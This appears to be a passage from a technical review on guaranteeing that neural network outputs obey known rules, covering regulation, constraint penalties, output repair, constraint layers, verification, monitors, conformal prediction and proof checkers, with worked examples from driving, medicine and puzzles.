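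AI regulations generally do not set a single permitted error rate. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout the system's life. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these requirements from August 2026 for most high-risk uses, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

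Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market after the developer shows the Food and Drug Administration that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. This limits how much worse the new device can be than the earlier one, but it doesn't require the developer to rule out every output that a doctor would find absurd.

Aviation has the strictest certification tradition, and neural networks fit it badly. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) explains that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets requirements according to how serious a failure would be, and reports that no standard for certifying machine learning had been released at the time. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) gives the main technical reason for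 the poor fit. Engineers traditionally check the possible paths through a program, but a neural network often has millions of intermediate calculations with no individual meaning, so they cannot check all the combinations.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded by starting with less demanding uses. In its 2020 roadmap, it set a target of 2025 for approving systems that assist people and 2035 for approving fully autonomous commercial flights. Its first guidance on machine learning, published in 2021, covered the lowest of its AI levels.

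Car standards come closer to addressing absurd outputs. Tambon and colleagues describe ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken and the software works as built. A network that has learned a misleading pattern fits this description well, but the standard gave no strict criteria for unfamiliar or deliberately altered inputs.

US vehicle law also requires a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a safety defect even if nobody has been hurt, so Waymo's low crash rate did not exempt it from correcting its cars' behaviour around school buses.

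## Building known facts into models and checking their outputs

How much a developer can reasonably do about contradictory outputs depends on the benefits and drawbacks of the available methods. Some only discourage a network from breaking a rule, while others make violations impossible or catch them afterwards.

### Adding requirements to the training loss

The simplest method adds a penalty for violations to the training loss. This turns a requirement into a soft constraint, because the network can still break it if that lowers the rest of the loss. For ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues added this term:

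penalty = *α* × the sum, over all requirements, of (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the network's scores satisfy a requirement, and *α* sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary logic has only true and false, so the team needed a way to calculate degrees of truth. Under the product rule, if *A* holds to degree *a* and *B* to degree *b*, then "not *A*" holds to degree 1 − *a*, and "*A* or *B*" holds to degree 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

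The requirement for traffic lights is "not red or not green". If a blurred light scores 0.55 for red and 0.60 for green, "not red" holds to degree 0.45 and "not green" to degree 0.40:

*t* = 1 − (1 − 0.45)(1 − 0.40) = 1 − 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.67

penalty = *α* × (1 − 0.67) = 0.33*α*

The penalty is the product of the two scores, so it links labels that the ordinary loss treats separately. Its push on the red score is proportional to the green score, and would be 60 times weaker if green scored 0.01. But it also pushes the green score down, even when the light is green. When *α* is 10, that downward push is at first stronger than the ordinary loss's upward push. This may be why a weight of 100 never gave the best accuracy in the team's experiments.

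The team also tried two other formulas. The Gödel rule sets the penalty to the smaller score, which is 0.55 here. The Łukasiewicz rule penalises only the amount by which the scores' sum exceeds 1, which is 0.15 here. Scores of 0.45 and 0.50 therefore incur no penalty under the Łukasiewicz rule, although both labels would pass a threshold of 0.4.

Each of the six driving models became more accurate with at least one of the three formulas, by 0.1 to 1.4 points out of 100. Some of that gain may be luck, since the team reported the best of three weights for each formula. The number of outputs with violations did not fall significantly. Boxes with no labels may also explain this, since two requirements call for labels that the ordinary loss penalizes when the box shows a patch of sky.

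The penalty seems most useful when labelled examples are scarce. When Stoian and colleagues trained one of the driving models on 20% of the labelled data, the Gödel penalty raised its accuracy from 26.8 to 30.8. With all the data, the Gödel penalty lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while the Łukasiewicz penalty raised it by 1.0. The product penalty made almost no difference at most data sizes.

A penalty on this scale also needs a lot of memory. The obvious way to calculate it uses a table with an entry for every combination of box, requirement and label. Stoian and colleagues estimate that for ten frames with 55,000 boxes each, 200 requirements and 50 labels, each table would take about 20 gigabytes, and the calculation needs five. Most requirements mention only two labels, so most entries are empty. The team skipped those entries and trained with all 243 requirements on a single 24-gigabyte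 graphics card.

### Repairing the output

A developer can instead leave the network unchanged and correct its output. Giunchiglia and colleagues did this with a maximum-satisfiability solver, a program that takes some conditions it must meet and others it may break for a penalty. The solver had to meet all 243 requirements and incurred a penalty for changing any of the network's 41 yes-or-no answers. It found the output that met every requirement with the lowest total penalty. No known method is fast for every possible set of requirements, but here each correction took about a millisecond at most.

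At first the solver weighted all changes equally, so it changed as few labels as possible. This made all six models less accurate, because a wrong repair can change as few labels as the right one. The network scored the shark photograph 0.9 for shark and 0.4 for fish, so it output "shark" without "fish". The solver could resolve this contradiction with one change, either by adding "fish", which gives the right answer, or by removing "shark", which leaves no labels.

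The team then made it more expensive to change answers that were likely to be right. The cost was the model's average precision for the label, a measure of how reliably it detects that label, multiplied by its confidence in the answer. If the average precision is 0.8 for both labels, the costs are:

removing "shark": 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

adding "fish": 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48

The solver now adds "fish". With these weights, the repair never made any of the six models less accurate. The results for the most accurate model were:

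| Version | Accuracy | Outputs with violations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.78 | at least 92% |
| Łukasiewicz penalty in training | 31.78 | no significant reduction |
| Repair with the fewest changes | 30.56 | none |
| Repair weighted by reliability | 30.78 | none |
| Penalty and weighted repair | 31.81 | none |

Nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came from the penalty, and all of the compliance came from the repair.

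The guarantee holds only at the threshold the developer used for the repair. The solver moves a score just across that threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5, a red score of 0.55 becomes 0.499. If someone later lowers the threshold to 0.4, the light is labelled both red and green again. The developer also has to discard empty boxes before the repair, or the solver will label a patch of sky as a road user.

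Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, found that repairing rule-breaking outputs by changing the fewest labels consistently raised accuracy on artificial tasks. The difference from the driving result probably comes from the scoring. They counted an output as correct only if every label was right. Since every correct answer obeyed the rules, an output that broke one was already wrong, and repairing it could not lower the score. The driving score gives credit for each correct label, so a repair that removes one lowers the score.

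### Layers that rule out violations

Developers have built rules into networks since before deep learning. In their survey, Giunchiglia and colleagues describe KBANN, a 1989 system that turned each rule into neurons and connections. Training then adjusted those connections along with the rest, which often corrupted the rules. Newer methods avoid this by placing a fixed calculation after the last trainable layer.

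Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, in *CCN+*, present a layer of this kind that works with any network. It restricts each score to an interval that the rules allow. For "not red or not green" and a threshold of 0.5, the steps are:

1. The developer puts the labels in order, for example green before red.
2. The network gives scores of 0.60 for green and 0.55 for red.
3. Green comes first, so nothing restricts it yet and it stays at 0.60.
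4. The rule limits red to at most 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, so the layer lowers it from 0.55 to 0.40.

Only "green" passes the threshold. If the order were reversed, red would stay at 0.55 and green would fall to 0.45, so the output would be "red". The rule forbids the combination but doesn't specify which colour is right, so the output depends on the order.

Working through labels in order can leave a later label with no allowed answer. Suppose the rules are that every shark is a fish and no dog is a fish, and the order is shark, dog, fish. If the layer accepts both "shark" and "dog", neither answer for "fish" satisfies the rules. To prevent this, a program works out in advance what the rules imply, in this case that no shark is a dog.

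*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) turned these layers into a software package that reads requirements from a text file. A developer can add a layer during training or attach it to a finished model. Accuracy on the driving videos rose from 28.8 to 30.3 when the layer was used in training. However, Buleshnyi and colleagues, who did not develop CCN+, found that its effect on accuracy ranged from slightly positive to slightly negative, and was worst with the most training data. They suggest that correcting labels one at a time works less well than searching for the nearest complete output that is admissible.

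Some requirements need no solver or list of rules because the developer can choose a form of output that cannot break them. The ten diabetes models gave risks that fell over time because each predicted a total separately. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting short- to long-term breast cancer risk from longitudinal mammographic screening history*, instead used one network that estimates the chance of a diagnosis in each year and adds these up:

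risk within *j* years = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + ... + *p*ⱼ

The model adds up the chances for each year, and none of them can be negative, so the total risk cannot fall over time. If the chances for the first three years are 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.6%, the total risks are 0.8%, 1.3% and 1.9%. The model's AUC for ten-year risk was 0.80, the highest of the models the team compared. The model also used earlier mammograms, so this result does not show that the running sum improved accuracy, but guaranteeing that the risk never falls takes only a few additions. Mirai, a 2021 model described in *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, also has a final layer that adds up yearly risks. The same approach would work for predicting water density in a lake. If a network predicts how much denser each layer is than the one above, and cannot output a negative difference,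 its predictions can never show denser water above lighter water.

### Casper and its costs

Older layers with guarantees become too slow when many outputs depend on one another. In 2026, Konathala and colleagues introduced Casper, a layer for outputs that each choose one of several values. If the network's top choice breaks a rule, Casper makes the smallest change that puts an allowed choice on top. In their example, a rule says that a shape must be yellow, but the network gives yellow 0.30, a second colour 0.50 and a third 0.20. Casper averages the first two and adds a tiny margin:

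yellow: 0.405; second colour: 0.395; third colour: 0.20

In effect, it picks the allowed value that the network scored highest. When there are several outputs, it goes through them in order, using hidden consequences worked out in advance, like those in the shark and dog example. These have to be worked out only once, but in the worst case the computation required grows exponentially with the number of earlier outputs that restrict a later one. If each output has ten possible values, each additional earlier output can multiply the computation by ten.

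One test required networks to read handwritten digits and add them up. A training pass took 1.5 seconds with two digits per sum and 240 seconds with 1,024. CCN+ took 27 seconds with two digits and exceeded the time limit with 16. The fastest method without a guarantee took 239 seconds with 1,024 digits, so the guarantee added almost no time at that size.

In another test, networks looked at a map from the video game Warcraft II and had to find the cheapest path between opposite corners. A path is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and reaches the goal:

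| Method | 12 × 12 map: valid | 12 × 12 map: cheapest | 30 × 30 map: valid | 30 × 30 map: cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
| Casper | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| Trained with Casper, used without it | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |

Casper made every path on the large map valid, but about 88% of those paths were not the lowest-cost ones, though some may have been close. The last row shows that nearly all of the benefit disappeared when the team removed the layer, so training with it taught the network very little about the rules. Konathala and colleagues also left out methods in which a network estimates the cost of each square and a standard algorithm then finds the path, an obvious alternative for a real route planner.

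Enforcing equations and limits on quantities requires a different kind of layer. In *T-SKM-Net*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one for electricity grids, where supply has to match demand and no line may carry too much power. The layer first moves the network's answer to a point where the equations hold, then repeatedly picks a badly broken limit and moves the answer just far enough to satisfy it. On a standard test grid, this took 4.27 milliseconds per case, over 25 times faster than a conventional solver. It produced no violations beyond a small tolerance, and its plans were at most 0.0025% short of the best possible.

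### Admissible but false

Suppose the blurred traffic light is red. The network gives 0.55 for red and 0.60 for green, and a repair or a layer changes the output from "red and green" to "green". The new output breaks no rule but is false, and it hides the contradiction that could have prompted the car to slow down. A developer who repairs outputs in a safety-critical system should therefore record each violation and pass it to the part of the system that decides how cautiously to act.

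The addition test has the same limit. Casper guarantees that the arithmetic is right, but not that the network has read the digits correctly. A network that reads 99.5% of digits correctly will read all 1,024 digits of a sum correctly only 0.6% of the time (0.995¹⁰²⁴).

*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) introduces the term "symbol correctness" for whether the symbols that a network passes to a solver match the truth. If a network reads 3 + 5 as 3 + 6, the solver correctly adds the wrong numbers and gets 9. If it reads 3 + 5 as 2 + 6, the solver gets the right answer, 8, from two misread digits. Checking only the final sum would miss this error, which could matter if someone used the digits for anything else.

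### Missing, mistaken and disputed requirements

A guarantee covers only the listed requirements. ROAD-R has no rule against moving towards the camera and away from it at the same time, so a repaired model could label a car as doing both without violating any requirement.

A mistaken requirement can do more damage in a layer than in a test. A person can look into an output that a test wrongly flags, but a layer changes the output every time. PiShield's documentation gives example rules under which a traffic light always has a colour and never has two. But British lights show red and amber together before turning green, and a light has no colour during a power cut. If a network correctly recognised red and amber, a layer enforcing these rules would remove one of the two labels. The ROAD-R requirement that cyclists cannot brake would similarly remove a correct label.

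Rules with rare exceptions become less worth enforcing as a model improves. Suppose a rule holds in 99.9% of cases, so 10,000 cases include ten exceptions, and that the network recognises all ten:

| | Weaker network | Better network |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that break the rule | 200 | 20 |
| Of these, correct exceptions | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, errors | 190 | 10 |

Enforcing the rule corrects up to 190 of the weaker network's errors and makes ten right answers wrong. For the better network, it introduces as many errors as it can correct. Writing exceptions into the rule, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light, helps only if the system can recognise them.

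A hard constraint is usually a poor choice when experts disagree about the requirement or when the requirement depends on the model's purpose, as with asthma and pneumonia. A normally dangerous drug combination may be the best option left for one patient. A system that can suggest it only with a doctor's explicit approval is safer than one with no rule and more useful than one that can never suggest it. When the right correction is a matter of medical judgement, experts can edit an additive model and see what they are changing.

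### Proving that a network obeys a requirement

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a finished network meets a requirement for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tested. Suppose a tiny network tells a car to brake when its score is positive. It has two inputs, *x* between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3, and makes two calculations:

*h* = the larger of 0 and *x* − *y*

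score = 2*h* − 0.1

The value of *x* − *y* can range from 0.1 to 0.5, so the score must be between 0.1 and 0.9. The score is always positive, which proves that the car will brake for all of the infinitely many inputs.

Tracking ranges like this is fast, but the ranges can be wider than the true ones. If a later layer subtracts *x* from itself, the result is always zero, but a program that tracks only ranges puts it between −0.2 and 0.2. Over many layers, the ranges can become so wide that the program can't prove a true statement. Exact methods account for whether each unit is on or off. Fifty units that could be either have about a million billion combinations, and although good programs can rule out many at once, the work can still become impractical. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* notes that guarantees for deep networks often rely on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

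Defining the range of inputs a proof must cover is often harder than the proof itself. A developer can try to prove that changing each pixel of a particular photograph by up to 1% will not alter the label "stop sign". But nobody can mathematically describe every image that contains a stop sign, so nobody can prove that a network recognises them all. Verification suits models whose inputs have clear meanings. For the pneumonia data, a verifier could try to prove that changing "no asthma" to "asthma" never lowers the predicted risk, whatever the other 45 facts about the patient are.

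### Monitors and fallbacks

A run-time monitor checks each output while the system is in use, and if an output fails, the system does something safer instead of acting on it. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose such a design for problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A network produces an answer and a conventional program checks it. If the answer fails, the network can try again with a description of the error, and after a set number of failures a conventional solver takes over. Every answer that reaches the user has therefore either passed the check or come from the solver.

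Their main example is Sudoku. Checking a completed grid takes less than a microsecond. A neural solver called AKOrN solved 89.5% of puzzles harder than those in its training data, so the fallback would handle the other 10.5%. But the network takes about 10 milliseconds per puzzle, while a conventional solver can finish the hardest ones in 42 microseconds, so an ordinary Sudoku would be better solved without the network. The design is more useful when the network does something the solver can't, such as reading handwritten digits, or when the solver is slow.

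Letting a model revise its answers can greatly reduce errors, even without a solver. Kong and colleagues cite work on planning delivery routes with 100 stops and fixed time windows, in which older neural planners produced impossible routes 38% of the time. A 2026 method that revises its routes up to ten times reduced that rate to 0.03%.

A solver cannot determine what is in front of a car, so a monitor in a car has to fall back on a cautious action, such as slowing down. In Tempe, a monitor could have reacted when Uber's software changed its label for Elaine Herzberg from "vehicle" to "other" and back, well before the car needed to brake hard. But a monitor that checks 30 frames a second and wrongly raises an alarm once in 10,000 frames will raise a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. Waiting until five frames in a row fail the check would remove many of these alarms, and at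 45 miles per hour the car would travel only about three metres in that time. Slowing down gently is a better first response than braking hard, because it does less harm when the alarm is false.

### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain, which means giving no answer and leaving the case to a person or another system. The simplest method is to abstain whenever its confidence is below a set level. If a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as asking a doctor, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20. This works if the confidence is accurate, but networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, where abstaining matters most.

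Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without relying on the model's confidence being accurate. Instead of one label, it outputs a set of labels that should contain the right one. The developer sets aside *n* examples that the network did not see in training and chooses an acceptable error rate *ε*. For each example, the developer calculates how badly the network did, for instance 1 minus its score for the right label. These numbers are then sorted from smallest to largest, and the cut-off *q* is the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at least 1 − *q*. The guarantee is:

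probability that the set contains the right label ≥ 1 − *ε*

With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, *q* is the 90th smallest number. If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 examples, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, but its sets will be large and not very useful.

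Suppose *q* is 0.7 and a blurred traffic light scores 0.50 for green, 0.45 for red and 0.05 for amber. The set contains green and red. It means that the light is red *or* green, so the two labels do not contradict each other, and a car can respond by preparing to stop.

The guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose 90% of a car's journeys are by day and 10% by night, and the set contains the right colour 98% of the time by day but only 18% of the time by night:

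0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%

The guarantee holds, but the system is useless at night. A developer who foresees this can calculate a separate cut-off for night driving, given enough examples, but nobody can do so for every combination of weather, place and camera fault. Without further assumptions, no method can make the guarantee hold for each individual case and keep the sets small enough to be useful.

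It also fails when new cases differ from the examples, as they do at a new hospital. It concerns outcomes under existing treatment, so it would not correct the asthma problem.

### Sources and checkers for language models

Retrieval lets a language model answer from relevant passages instead of relying on memory alone. A search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input. This helps most with rare facts such as birthdays, and lets the model link each statement to its source. In NOHARM, the clinical tools that search medical sources had the lowest rates of severe error. But the search can find an outdated page or miss the important one, and the model can misread a good source.

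A developer can also restrict what a model can write. The RAIL paper describes layers that give zero probability to any continuation that would break a rule, such as the grammar of a programming language. A rule for dates could stop a model from writing "30 February", but not from giving a valid date that is wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave Adam Kalai's birthday as 3 July.

Strong external checkers exist in mathematics and programming. Lean, a computer language for proofs, has a small core program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Kong and colleagues compare two 2025 systems on miniF2F, a set of competition problems. Kimina-Prover solved about 53% in a single attempt, while BFS-Prover-V2, which checks each step with Lean and goes back when one fails, solved 95%. The systems differ in other ways, so checking does not account for the whole gap. Checking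 also means that nobody has to trust the model, since a proof that Lean accepts is correct however the model found it.

Lean can only check the theorem it is given. If someone mistranslates a question from English into Lean, the result can be a valid proof of the wrong statement. Similarly, a program that passes all its tests can fail on a case nobody tested. Most medical advice has no equivalent of Lean, since no program can tell from the text alone whether a patient needs a referral.

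A model with access to a checker may not use it properly. Kong and colleagues list three common failures. The model may answer without calling the checker, translate the problem wrongly, or ignore a correct result that conflicts with its own answer. They argue that the surrounding software should therefore run the check every time, so that the model cannot skip or override it. Even then, the model may still translate the problem wrongly.

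### Are built-in rules necessary, or is better training enough?

Kong and colleagues argue that certified correctness requires symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and programs that apply them. They limit the claim to cases where people can state the constraints exactly, checking a solution is easy compared with finding one, and violations have serious consequences.

Their strongest evidence is how networks perform on unfamiliar puzzles. SATNet, a network from 2019, solved 98.3% of Sudokus with 31 to 42 given digits but only 3.2% of those with 17 to 34, although the rules were identical. AKOrN did much better, but reached 89.5% only by generating 4,096 candidate solutions per puzzle and choosing among them. A system that used a network only to read the digits and left the rest to a solver satisfied the rules every time, after training on 25 examples. That comparison favours the solver,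 because its developers gave it the rules that SATNet and AKOrN had to learn.

The opposing view is that larger models and better training will make such violations too rare to matter. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning has often overcome objections like this, but reply that GPT-5 solved only 33% of a set of difficult Sudoku variants. This is weak evidence about the limits of training, since GPT-5 dates from 2025 and much stronger models have come out since.

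Buleshnyi and colleagues provide better evidence for the opposing view. They trained a network that predicts its outputs one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, and never showed it the rules. With two rules per output, their network broke the rules in 1.1% of cases, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary network. With four rules per output, their network broke none. It was also 7.5 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network, whereas using a solver to repair the ordinary network's outputs improved accuracy by 3.9 points.

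So a network can learn rules from examples if its design lets each output depend on the others. Kong and colleagues said they would give up their position if a purely neural system kept violations below 1% on unfamiliar cases. Buleshnyi and colleagues' result does not meet that condition, because they tested their system on cases like those in its training data. They also note that the system offers no guarantee, and suggest combining it with a solver.

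Where the three conditions hold, I think Kong and colleagues have the better argument. Even if training reduced violations to one in a million, establishing that rate would require about three million test cases without a violation, and we still wouldn't know which outputs were wrong. A check that takes a microsecond can determine this for each output, so there is little reason to leave it out.

But many of the most harmful errors do not meet these conditions. No simple check can show that a risk score counts an illness as protective because patients who had it were treated well, that a treatment plan lacks the one referral the patient needs, or that a light labelled "green" is red. For these errors, better data, better training and evidence about what happened to similar patients or on similar roads matter more than the choice of rules.
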